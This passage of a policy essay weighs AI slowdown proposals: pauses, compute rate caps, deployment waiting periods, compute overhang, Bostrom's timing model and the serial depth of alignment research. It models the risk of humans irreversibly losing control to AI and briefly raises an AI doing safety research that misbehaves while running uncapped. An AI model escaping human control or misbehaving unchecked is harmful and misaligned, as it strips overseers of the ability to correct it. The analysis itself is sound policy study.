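Amodei and the advocates of a long halt disagree about how many years people need, but both expect people to put those years to use. Skeptics argue that people would waste the time, and that an industry forced to stop could restart in worse hands. They also object that medicines and economic growth would arrive later, and that people would spend longer exposed to the dangers of AI already in use. Someone can accept any one of these arguments and reject the rest. Some critics also suspect the motives of the people asking for time.

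### Time without a deadline

In 1955 the historian C. Northcote Parkinson joked that work expands to fill the time people have for it. If he was right, a delay changes when people finish preparing for a new AI model, but not how well prepared they are. Suppose a company needs four months to build a monitoring system, and its managers always start four months before a new model is due. They start in month 2 if the model is due in month 6, and in month 14 if a rate cap delays it to month 18. Either way, they finish the same system just before release.

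A rate cap seems especially open to this objection because it has no end date and slows progress so gradually that people may not notice they have gained any time. But new models keep arriving under a cap, and each one acts as a kind of deadline, which an open-ended pause would not provide.

Some supporters of a pause share the worry. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (August 2026) is by a pause advocate who became more wary after talking to a contributor at the research group Anima Labs, and who now doubts that people can "do the science during a pause". A reader disagrees in a comment, saying that *AI 2040* lays out many of the necessary steps and that they look achievable with enough political will. Another supporter complains, in *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, that "we've already wasted 3 years" on weak policy requests. A skeptic could ask why the next three years would go better,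 but the companies were racing throughout the past three, so those years are poor evidence of what people do when the pressure eases.

The best reply is to decide how to use the time before it begins. Larsen and Dean think the year they hope to gain from limiting research compute would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use it to put a more durable policy in place, such as Plan A or Plan S. That gives officials a specific policy to deliver and a deadline.

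But naming a task does not make anyone do it. A stronger remedy is what Leicht calls a safety gate, a standard that a company must meet before it may develop its AI further. A company that sits idle through a fixed delay can carry on when the time is up, whereas a gate makes it wait until it has done the work. A rate cap contains no gate, so a government worried about drift would have to add one.

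### Stopping and starting again

In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argues that even people who care mainly about catastrophic risk should oppose a pause. He thinks AI development is going better than anyone could reasonably have hoped. Progress has stayed close to the limits of the available hardware, so there is little compute overhang, and governments only have to watch the few organizations with enormous data centers. Several private companies share the lead, and liberal democracies control most of the supply chain. He argues that a pause would put these advantages at risk.

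Leicht also doubts that politicians would pass the pause that safety advocates want. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centers. Its potential supporters worry about jobs, the environment and the concentration of wealth, and most of those causes have bigger constituencies than catastrophic risk. With elections approaching, Leicht expects such a coalition to pass the domestic part of a pause quickly and leave the international treaty for later. He thinks this would be the worst outcome, because chips, money and talent would move to countries where American voters have no influence. A treaty that left out even one country could have the same result.

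*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply by a supporter of a pause, objects that a pause is meant to improve the situation, not replace it with a random new one. The supporter thinks that having several companies in the lead only drives the race, and that it hardly matters who leads a race that probably ends in extinction. Leicht would rather start with transparency rules, build up independent auditing, and then pass narrow laws to fix whatever the auditors find. The supporter asks what he would do if the auditors found a system so dangerous that only a global pause would help.

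In the comments, Leicht concedes that he had not properly explained why a pause would reshuffle anything, and he offers a mostly financial explanation. A pause would frighten investors, and today's leading companies might not survive in their present form. But everyone would know that advanced AI was possible, and determined groups would look for other ways to build it, perhaps by methods that regulators could not easily see.

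A slowdown that kept the companies in business might avoid this. In his November essay, Leicht writes that a pause still looks like a "blunder" but that pacing "seems different". He suggests that pacing could even protect the industry, because a government that suddenly finds AI moving too fast may respond with something close to nationalization. He would combine limits on inputs such as compute with safety gates and limits on how much progress companies may make at a time. A rate cap is an input limit, a kind he thinks companies could game fairly easily.

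Many supporters of pacing want only a mild slowdown. Ball signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes him as wanting a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate". Such a slowdown involves no restart, so most of Leicht's objection does not apply to it, but it also gives people less time.

He also fears that a failed attempt at a pause would sour the politics of AI for years. *AI Pause: The Case for ASAP* guesses the opposite, that pausing once would make a second pause much more likely. It adds that nobody can stop AI development exactly when it becomes necessary, because stopping takes time. Both political predictions are guesses, and a gradual measure such as a rate cap would not test either of them well.

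### Medicines and growth that arrive later

Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who co-wrote *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*) has argued against long pauses in two essays. In 2023 he was unsure about a brief pause but thought an indefinite one would probably do more harm than good. He put the chance that society would hold advanced AI back for more than ten years, with no fixed end date, at 10 to 50 percent. He argued that a pause meant to be temporary could easily become permanent, as Germany's three-month stop on nuclear power did. If companies had to prove an AI safe, and the main fear was that it might be hiding its intentions, they might not manage it for decades.

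Barnett expects each extra year of research to add less than the one before, while the losses from delay keep growing as people go without wealth and cures for disease. Meanwhile, the cost of training a dangerous model would fall, so governments would have to watch more and more people. He thinks sustaining a ban for more than a few decades might require a global police state.

Supporters of a pause often say they favor technology in general and make an exception only for AI. In his later essay, Barnett says he thinks this position will become less credible, because simple economic models predict that AI able to replace human labor would raise growth rates tenfold or more. Nearly all growth would then come from AI, so stopping AI would amount to stopping progress. He compares pausing AI to pausing electricity in 1880.

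Delaying AI could mean losing a great deal of economic output. Suppose AI would raise growth from 3 to 30 percent a year. After a two-year delay, the economy would be 37 percent smaller than it would have been. But it would reach any given level of wealth only two years late, so a short delay that lowers the risk of catastrophe is much easier to justify than an indefinite one.

Beren Millidge, replying to this kind of argument in September 2026, thinks a well-designed pause could even speed up other technology for a while. In his view, the dangerous part of AI research is the narrow part that makes AI better at improving AI. AI systems are good at whatever their developers train them to do, so companies could move chips and staff from self-improvement to biology or materials science. He estimates that devoting all of a leading model's compute and data to biology could make the model 10 to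 100 times more capable in that field. Without a pause, he expects companies racing to improve their AI to outbid scientists for computing power.

Millidge admits that progress in other fields would eventually fall behind what unrestricted AI could have achieved. His proposed pause would also be harder to enforce than a ban on large data centers, because inspectors would have to check which data and practice tasks went into each big training run. Companies would argue that practice tasks in AI research also helped their biology models.

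A uniform rate cap would slow a biology project as much as an AI project of the same size. At the level Aguirre proposes, the cap would hardly slow a biology project. At a hundredth of that level, a biology project of 10^26 FLOP would take 3.2 years. A cap strict enough to delay AI by years would therefore need exemptions to keep the benefits Millidge describes, and inspectors would have to police those exemptions.

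People have also barely begun to use the AI they have. At the Dreamforce conference in September, Amodei estimated that businesses had captured only 5 to 10 percent of the value of existing models, according to Huxiu's report *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026). If he is right, growth could continue for years after models stopped improving. Medicine would benefit more slowly, because new treatments still need clinical trials.

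### Lives lost by waiting against risk avoided

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) formally models what is lost by waiting. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, who has to decide how long to wait for a better surgeon. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

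The basic model counts only people alive now. On average, they have 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, which is how long people would live if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. The yearly chance of dying stays constant until superintelligence arrives, and launching it either kills everyone or succeeds. If the only choice were to launch immediately or never, the average person would gain from a launch at any risk of death below 97 percent, because a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth slightly more than 40 years.

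Waiting makes sense in the model when safety work reduces the risk. Suppose a launch today has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and each year of safety work halves that chance. After a wait of *T* years, the average person's expected remaining life, in years, is:

40 × (1 − e^(−*T*/40)) + 1,400 × e^(−*T*/40) × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5^*T*)

The first part is the time people live during the wait. The second is the 1,400 years, multiplied by the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch.

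| Wait | Die while waiting | Risk at launch | Survive both | Expected years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20% | 80% | 1,120 |
| 1 year | 2.5% | 10% | 87.8% | 1,230 |
| 2.6 years | 6.3% | 3.3% | 90.6% | 1,271 |
| 10 years | 22.1% | 0.02% | 77.9% | 1,099 |

The best wait in this case is 2.6 years. The first year brings almost three quarters of the gain, which supports Amodei's hopes for a year or two. A ten-year wait is slightly worse than no wait, because more people die of ordinary causes in that time than the extra safety saves.

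These results depend heavily on how fast the risk falls. With the same 20 percent starting risk, the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show that the best wait is about eight months if safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year. If it cuts the risk by 1 percent a year, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately. If people waste the time, as Parkinson's law suggests, the model gives no reason to wait. A rate cap that slowed AI safety research along with everything else would also weaken the case for waiting, because the risk would fall more slowly.

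The constant death rate exaggerates how many people would die during a short wait. If people have an average of 40 years left, a constant rate means that 2.5 percent die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day among about 8.2 billion people is only 0.8 percent a year. With that lower rate during the wait, the best delay in the worked case becomes a little over four years.

More seriously, the model leaves out everyone who has not been born yet. Bostrom acknowledges this and says other factors matter to what is best overall. If future generations count, extinction is far worse than delay, and Bostrom notes that he showed in 2003 how even very long delays could then be worthwhile. But governments seldom give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, so his narrower standard may be closer to how they decide.

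Bostrom favors speed in many of his scenarios, and Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads his paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom also favors a short pause once developers have an AGI, an AI about as capable as people across most mental tasks, because researchers can then study the real system instead of guessing from weaker ones. He expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that. A rate cap imposed today would use up much of its delay before this productive period began. Amodei thinks current models already offer researchers plenty to study. If so, the earlier time is worth more than Bostrom assumes.

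### More months with the AI already in use

Delay also extends the time people spend with AI that may already be dangerous, which is the state hazard in Gan's model. Bostrom thinks that if death rates change sharply around the arrival of AGI, they are more likely to rise than fall. Systems just short of AGI could help people make biological weapons or run swarms of armed drones, and could raise tensions enough to start a major war. In the worked example above, doubling the yearly death rate would cut the best wait from 2.6 to 1.6 years.

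A pause on new models does little about this danger. The commenter on *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* accepts that AI agents would still be active in the world during a pause and calls that a separate problem. A rate cap on inference would at least slow those agents down.

The best reply is that a given model becomes less dangerous as defenders learn how people misuse it, repair the software it can attack and block its most harmful uses. Leicht points out that releasing AI in stages becomes much harder if defenders are still struggling to cope with Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, when an open-source equivalent appears.

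Suppose a new model adds 0.02 a month to the total hazard, and defenders halve that rate every six months. The model adds 0.087 in its first six months and 0.043 in the next six. If a company releases a second, equally dangerous model after six months, the two add 0.130 in that second period, three times what the first would have added alone. Under these assumptions, slower releases reduce the danger in each year, even though people spend longer with each model. Slowing releases helps more with software, which engineers can repair, than with biological weapons, against which defenses take much longer to build.

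### Suspicions about motive

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, distrusts the people calling for a slowdown. At Dreamforce, he urged the industry to run as fast as it could and said it needed no new laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). He regards safety as an engineering problem. He thinks a company that lacks confidence in its system should fix it before release, but that this is no reason for the whole industry to slow down.

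Huang went further in a CBS interview that month, putting the chance of the world ending by 2030 at zero and saying of the AI leaders who warn of catastrophe that "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons* (Hong, 2026) quotes him as saying that he does not know their motives. But he also suggested that the companies are "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have". In August he had said that AI labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control, according to *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026).

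His theory has some basis, since Amodei's plan would require the government to relax antitrust law so that companies could coordinate. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic would also give outside evaluators employee-level access and let them publish unfavorable findings. Huang has an interest of his own, because Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, which would need fewer of them if they slowed their research.

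Chinese officials objected to the geopolitical part of Amodei's September essay. He had warned that everyone, including Americans, would be in serious danger if China pulled ahead in AI. He also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese access to data centers abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) links these requests to Beijing's response.

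The Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance and served nobody's interest, and he called for all parties to develop AI openly and together. His remarks in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) do not mention the Cold War, though news reports attribute that description to Beijing. The state-run newspaper Global Times also dismissed Amodei's essay, according to Castillo and Chan's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). China's complaint is easy to understand, because Amodei asked for its cooperation in a global slowdown while proposing to keep it behind.

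John Strand, who owns a computer security company, told TechRadar for its article *Pacing The Frontier* that he had been inclined to see the calls for a slowdown as "purely performative". He then decided that whether they were sincere almost didn't matter, because the United States and China both have enormous incentives to keep going.

People with selfish motives can still be right that AI is moving too fast, but their motives matter more for predicting how they would use the time. A company that wanted a slowdown mainly to protect its position would benefit from every month of delay whether or not it finished any safety work, so it would have little reason to hurry that work.

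## How many months a cap would buy

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, and the AI Futures Project wants about ten. Whether a compute cap could provide either depends on how much research slows when researchers lose chips. A company that lost three quarters of its chips would probably keep more than a quarter of its research speed, because its staff would drop the least promising experiments first, run others at a smaller scale, and continue thinking and writing code.

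Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, again makes the speed of capability research depend on a power of the compute it uses:

speed = *φ* × *C*^*ε*

*C* is the compute used for capability research, and *φ* is how productive that research is with the help of the best current model. If the exponent *ε* is one half, as before, a quarter of the compute gives half the speed.

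Gan's path from the first AI that can take over a company's coding to AI that outdoes top experts takes 18 months at full speed. The company starts with half its compute in capability research, and its total compute doubles every six months. If it halves that share, research runs at 71 percent of the speed it would otherwise have at the same date and with equally good models, and the company finishes 4.1 months late. Without growth in compute, the same cut would delay it by 7.5 months. Growth shortens the delay because the work that gets pushed back is done when the company has more chips.

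A fixed cap in FLOP/s removes that growth. The table extends Gan's arithmetic to such a cap and to two other values of the power, and gives the delay in months on a path that takes 18 months at full speed.

| Limit on capability research | Power 0.3 | Power 0.5 | Power 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the usual share of compute | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 15 percent of compute instead of 64 percent | 6.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
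| FLOP/s frozen at the starting level | 7.0 | 13.7 | 22.6 |
| FLOP/s frozen at a quarter of the starting level | 19.9 | 45.3 | 89.3 |

With a power of one half, a freeze that removes no chips on its first day delays the company more than a cut from 64 to 15 percent does. Without the freeze, the company would have eight times as much compute by month 18. Uncertainty about the power also matters more under a fixed cap like the freeze. As the power rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the delay from the freeze roughly triples, while the delay from the cut grows by about 60 percent.

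Both frozen rows assume that the cap covers all of the company's capability research together, unlike Aguirre's cap, which applies to each system.

### How uncertain the power is

Gan assumes a power of one half, but the AI Futures Project uses 0.7, according to *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, go about five times as fast. With Gan's power, it would go only 3.2 times as fast.

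The power probably also changes as AI takes over the research. With fewer chips, human researchers can run fewer experiments. When AI does the research, fewer chips also mean fewer researchers, so research should slow down more.

A related dispute is whether clever researchers can make up for missing experiments. If every advance needs a certain amount of testing, fixed compute limits research speed however many AI researchers a company adds. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats this as the best objection to the idea that AI could improve itself explosively without more hardware, but says the limit would probably matter only in the late stages. If so, companies could work around a cap on experiments for much of that process. A cap that also covered the chips running their AI researchers would be harder to work around.

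*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead compares growth rates. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. In the paper's model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The paper tests this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In both, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, and the slope was the same even though the families use different algorithms.

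Under OpenAI's own forecasts of its compute, the model predicts that AI able to do month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability will arrive seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. But the model relies on the steady growth of compute and time horizons between 2019 and 2025, when people still did most AI research. If AI now improves algorithms quickly without much more compute, a slowdown in chips would delay such AI by less than seven years. The test on Llama and Qwen can't show whether this is happening, because it covers the compute used to train a model and not the compute researchers use to find better methods.

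### A year from moving chips to other work

Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting capability research to 15 percent of a company's compute, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year, though they call the estimate rough. In their example, a company before the limit uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research, 19 percent for serving customers, and 4 percent each for safety classifiers and other research, while 7 percent sits idle. The limit would cut capability research to less than a quarter of its previous share.

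That cut adds about nine months on Gan's path if the power is one half. The two figures are reasonably close, although Gan's path starts later, when AI can already take over the coding.

The year also depends on what auditors count as capability research. Larsen and Dean include experimenting on algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and the company's own use of AI for any of these. They also count customers' conversations if the company later trains on them. With a narrower definition, a company could technically obey the limit while moving the work into a category that auditors didn't count. Officials enforcing a rate cap on research would need a similar definition, unless they capped all uses of AI equally.

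Larsen and Dean point out that slowing AI requires either reducing one of its inputs (training compute, experiment compute, human labor and AI labor) or making companies use those inputs less efficiently. Limiting capability research reduces three of the four, since AI labor also runs on chips. Other measures affect only one, and companies can keep using the rest.

### Why a 60-day wait costs so little

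Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much delay a waiting period would cause by restricting AI labor. He generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the same group's latest takeoff model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

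| Waiting period | AI research fully automated (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work automated (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

Lifland's figures are medians from wide distributions. The two sets of results fit together well, but they only weakly confirm each other because both come from the AI Futures Project's modeling. If that modeling overstates how much AI will speed up research, both sets are wrong in the same direction.

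Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are small because companies continue their research while they wait, using the best model that has already finished its wait. That model is only slightly behind the newest one. Suppose, for illustration, that the help researchers get from AI doubles every six months. A company that must use models at least 60 days old still gets about 80 percent of the help the newest models would give. If its research slows in proportion, it loses about ten weeks of progress in a year.

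Häggström counts each of the six 14-day waits as a complete stop, which gives a total of 84 days. That total is more than twice the 37 days that Gould and Bostock found.

The same wait slows a company more when AI improves faster. If the help from AI doubled every two months, a company using models two months old would get only half the help that the newest models could give. This fits with *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, 2026), which concludes that a limit on research compute slows companies immediately, while a waiting period has longer-lasting benefits. Lifland and Dean would combine the two if politics allowed. They consider the limit on compute about as good as the wait or slightly better, and would push for whichever proved clearly more feasible.

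A rate cap on inference would also restrict AI labor. Companies could use their newest model immediately, but each copy would run more slowly or do less work, so the published estimates for waiting periods are a poor guide to the effect of a rate cap. A low cap could reduce the help a company gets from AI by much more than a fifth, while Aguirre's proposed cap might barely reduce it.

### One training run, six weeks late

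Anthropic's six-week delay to a single pretraining run, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, has an even smaller effect. Lifland's median estimate is that it delays dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though he thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect.

A six-week delay can shrink to three days because the rest of the company keeps working. Researchers can use the idle chips for experiments, existing models keep writing code, and engineers find better ways to train. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a run that starts six weeks late needs about 12 percent less compute to reach the same level. The delayed model can therefore be better than the one the company would have trained six weeks earlier.

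*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, LessWrong, 2026) proposes a waiting period designed with this problem in mind. A company would file a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model with an auditor and then wait, perhaps 10 days at first and eventually 90, before using that version for anything except safety tests. It could keep training during the wait, because blocking training too would let untried algorithms pile up and give companies a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

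A rate cap is harder to work around than a delay to a single training run because it continues to apply. But if it covers only training, companies can carry on with everything else, just as they could during a delay. To gain a year, a government would have to continuously limit training, experiments and AI labor at the same time.

### Research that fits on eight chips

Even a strict cap may leave researchers free to find better algorithms. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett tried to measure how much compute this work requires. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is not the Barnett who opposes long pauses.

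He collected 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or their predecessors. For each one, he used the original research to estimate the total FLOP of the published experiments and the FLOP/s of the researchers' hardware. He then counted how many of the innovations would have fitted under caps of various sizes.

A cap of eight Nvidia H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of the algorithmic innovations Barnett studied, as would a cap on total operations at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless they are very tight.

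His hardware cap is the closest proposal in this literature to a rate cap on research, though it limits the chips each researcher or company may own. Eight H100s perform about 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and Aguirre's proposed cap is 12,500 times higher. At full speed, those eight chips could take under an hour and a half to repeat all the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

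A limit on speed can still stop work that a limit on total operations would allow. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations. One of these was ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips. It needed very little calculation but required hardware equal to about 50 H100s, because nobody can test such a method on eight chips.

Barnett's count may overstate or understate the effect of caps. Researchers under a cap could run their chips for longer or design cheaper experiments, so some of the innovations he rules out would still have appeared. But he counted only the experiments that researchers published. Their failed attempts also used compute, and engineers often need far more compute to check that a method works in a large model. He also left out the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and all improvements to the later stages of training.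 He didn't weight the innovations by importance, so losing half of them could mean losing much more or much less than half the progress.

The amounts of compute are also growing quickly. Among innovations that used more than negligible compute, total operations grew about 2.5-fold a year and hardware speed about 2.1-fold. If those trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need 10^24 FLOP of experiments and hardware capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, or about a thousand H100s. Eight H100s would take four years to run those experiments. At 10^18 FLOP/s they would take 11.6 days, and at Aguirre's 10^20 FLOP/s less than three hours. Barnett thinks caps near the 2028 medians might slow algorithmic progress, and they would still be 10 to 100 times lower than what companies used to train leading models in 2025.

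### Better software loosens a fixed cap

Innovations that occur despite the cap make it less effective. If software efficiency triples every year, a system running at the same FLOP/s does three times as much useful work after one year and nine times as much after two. To hold useful work constant, officials would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year.

Tripling is close to the measured rate. Barnett, like Scher and colleagues, cites an estimate of about three times a year, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* puts it at about 3.5 times. At the higher rate, a fixed cap would be about twelve times looser after two years. Both estimates predate the summer of 2026, when Amodei says progress became drastically faster, so today's rate may be higher.

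At either rate, a cap of 10^18 FLOP/s would allow as much useful work after about four years as a cap of 10^20 does today. In the earlier example, a cap of 10^18 stretched a 10^26 FLOP project to 3.2 years. A government that wanted a ten-year delay would therefore have to tighten its cap several times, and each time companies would have to slow down systems that had been legal the year before.

Better algorithms would erode the cap more slowly if the cap also held back the research that produces them. Barnett's trends suggest that this effect will grow, since a cap that would hardly have hindered researchers in 2017 would stop many of their experiments in 2028. Some improvements also work only in very large models, so they would do little for anyone who obeyed the cap. But algorithms are easy to copy, so if one country leaves its researchers uncapped and they publish their methods, the cap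 will become less effective everywhere else.

### When lifting the cap gives the time back

Compute overhang is computing capacity that builds up unused under a limit and allows a sudden jump when the limit ends. How much overhang a rate cap creates depends on whether companies keep buying chips they can't use at full speed.

Gan's path shows that much of the gained time can be lost when a freeze ends. If research compute stays frozen at its starting level, the company finishes 13.7 months late. If the government lifts the freeze after two years and the company has kept buying chips, it can immediately use 16 times as much compute for research. Assuming research speed scales with the square root of compute, research then goes four times as fast. The company completes the last quarter of the work in under two months instead of almost eight, and finishes 7.8 months late. If the freeze lasts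 one year, the company finishes less than two months late.

The jump in capabilities when a cap ends may harm society more than the lost months, because the most capable systems arrive closest together. A government that still controlled the timing could reduce the jump by raising the cap in steps. It would lose that control if the cap ended because an agreement collapsed.

Forethought makes this criticism of Plan A, which stops most software progress around 2030 but lets companies keep adding chips. Forethought estimates that the world's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Under the AI Futures Project's own estimate of a fivefold speedup for each tenfold increase in compute, an intelligence explosion would go 25 times as fast if the deal failed in 2033 and about 600 times as fast if it failed in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year would take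 two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. With Gan's power of one half, the speedups would be 10-fold and 100-fold, so it would take about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040.

Unused algorithms add to the danger. Under Plan A, researchers could publish new methods that the governments judged too dangerous to use, and anyone who broke the agreement could adopt all of them at once. A rate cap could leave a similar stock of methods that researchers had tested on small models but nobody had been allowed to try at full scale.

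Progress might not catch up completely. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, which considers a pause in the growth of training runs, argues that AI progress on the whole feeds on itself, so companies that stop growing lose some momentum and a full return to the old trend becomes less realistic. AI Impacts also asks how much better it is to spread two years' worth of progress over two years than to have it all at once at the end. The answer depends partly on how much alignment researchers need powerful models to study, since a sudden jump gives them almost no time with each one.

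Forethought leans toward avoiding the overhang by stopping the growth of chips first and letting software improve slowly. The drawbacks are that a secret project can steal an algorithm more easily than a data center, and that new software may produce AI whose reasoning is harder to follow. But governments that start this way can allow more chips later if software proves too dangerous. If they let chips grow first, reversing course would require persuading people to destroy valuable data centers and factories.

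## Whether alignment research turns extra months into safety

Extra months are worth most for work that more people and chips can't speed up. Toby Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, calls this property serial depth. Some projects have a long series of stages, each of which can't start until the previous one is complete. A builder has to finish the structure of one story of a skyscraper before starting the next, however large the crew. If alignment research is like this, a company can't make up for lost months by hiring.

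Ord, a philosopher, discusses five ways in which the timing of work on existential risk affects its value. He is least certain about serial depth, the need to do some stages of work one after another. The examples he knows from business involve a couple of years at most. If alignment research resembles them, the extra year or two that Amodei wants could allow one more full sequence of stages.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute assumes much longer sequences in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). He imagines that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of those, 900 can be split into separate five-year pieces, which enough researchers could finish in five years. The other 100 consist of four separate pieces that each take 25 years, however many researchers are hired. If AGI is 26 years away, researchers finish just in time. If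 someone brings AGI forward by two years, they fail, even if doing so gets all 900 years of the other work done.

People usually cite this toy model against speeding AI up, but it also weakens the case for short delays. Two extra years let the project finish in time only if AGI would otherwise have arrived in year 23 or 24. If AGI is five years away, a two-year delay still leaves 18 years of work on the longest pieces.

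Soares doesn't claim that the real numbers are 900 and 100. He bases his view on the history of mathematics and physics, where he thinks fields often develop around slightly wrong concepts until a new generation replaces them. If alignment needs three such replacements, he doubts that five years would be enough, however many people worked on it. He expects theoretical work on how minds pursue goals to be the most serial. If researchers had good tools for looking inside an AI, many people could study it at the same time. Observing how current models behave is also easier to divide among many people.

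Several replies to Soares dispute that the slow kind of work is what matters. One reader points out that his examples all come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial. Wartime governments, by contrast, have sped up engineering by putting more people on it. Another reader responds that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle. A third thinks a theory may be unnecessary, because if researchers have practical methods that work on the next generation of AI, that generation can help them improve those methods before the following one arrives.

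Amodei wants to use an extra year or two mostly for work such as monitoring models, repairing training tasks and writing tests, which Soares would expect to go faster with more people. That makes Amodei's figure of one to two years more plausible, but it also raises the question of why companies don't hire more people and give them more chips now. The case for a delay is stronger where each result determines the next experiment, as it often does in interpretability.

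### When AI does the safety research

AIs doing research can shorten a sequence of steps because they can think faster than people. If an AI did Soares's 25-year pieces at ten times human speed and never had to wait for an experiment, it would finish in two and a half years. A rate cap on inference limits this speed. By Aguirre's estimate of what a model needs to handle text at human speed, a cap of 10^16 FLOP/s would hold a single line of AI thought to between one and ten times that speed. A company could still run thousands of separate systems on unrelated problems, so the cap would mostly slow serial work rather than parallel work. Aguirre's own cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would hardly slow a single line of thought.

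The cap would also slow capability research done by AI, so its effect on safety depends on how much safety research people complete for each step forward in capability. The table shows the safety learning per step of capability for a hypothetical company that uses half its compute for capability research and 5 percent for safety research. A value of 1 means no change from an uncapped company. In this example, a cap cuts compute to a quarter, and the speed of chip-dependent research of both kinds varies with the square root of compute, so capability research runs at half speed.

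| What the cap covers | Half of safety learning needs no chips | All safety learning needs chips |
|---|---|---|
| Every use of compute | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Capability research only | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Capability research only, with the freed chips moved to safety research | 3.9 | 5.8 |

If all safety research depended on chips, a uniform cap would achieve nothing by this measure, because safety discoveries and new models would arrive in the same order, only later. Any gain from a uniform cap comes from work that doesn't need chips, such as human thought and the lessons companies learn from watching models in use. Exempting safety research from the cap raises the gain, and moving the freed chips to safety research raises it much more.

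Officials would have to decide what qualifies for the exemption. In a companion paper on who should pay for safety compute, Gan notes that cloud providers can tell training jobs from inference jobs, but that telling safety research from capability research is harder. Gan adds that genuine safety research can make AI more capable. One reader who replied to Soares gives the example of scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check. Many of these methods also improve the AI's performance if they work.

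Soares is skeptical of research that advances both alignment and capabilities. He occasionally hears people justify a project by saying it helps alignment more than capabilities, and his impression is that they are using up serial time to get a bit more of the parallel work done. Exempting those projects from the cap would undo some of the delay. It would also let some of the most capable AI systems run at full speed, so the cap would offer no protection if one of the AIs doing safety research misbehaved.

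### Almost six halvings in thirty months

Gan turns the question into arithmetic in his model of a leading AI company. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces both state hazard and step hazard:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × *e*^(−*S*)

Each addition of 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard. In the basic model, knowledge stays useful, so a method that researchers develop on today's AI protects people equally well from every later AI.

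On his 18-month path to AI that outdoes top experts, going at full speed carries a 75 percent chance that people irreversibly lose control. A regulator wants to promise that the hazard of losing control will never exceed 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three leading companies. The regulator also wants to promise that no milestone will arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival would then catch up. The whole path can therefore take at most 30 months.

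Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the limit. Reducing it to the limit takes about 5.8 halvings. If the company devotes all its compute to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so it needs at least 17.2 months, which fits within the 30. But if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, the company needs more than 30 months, and no policy can keep both promises.

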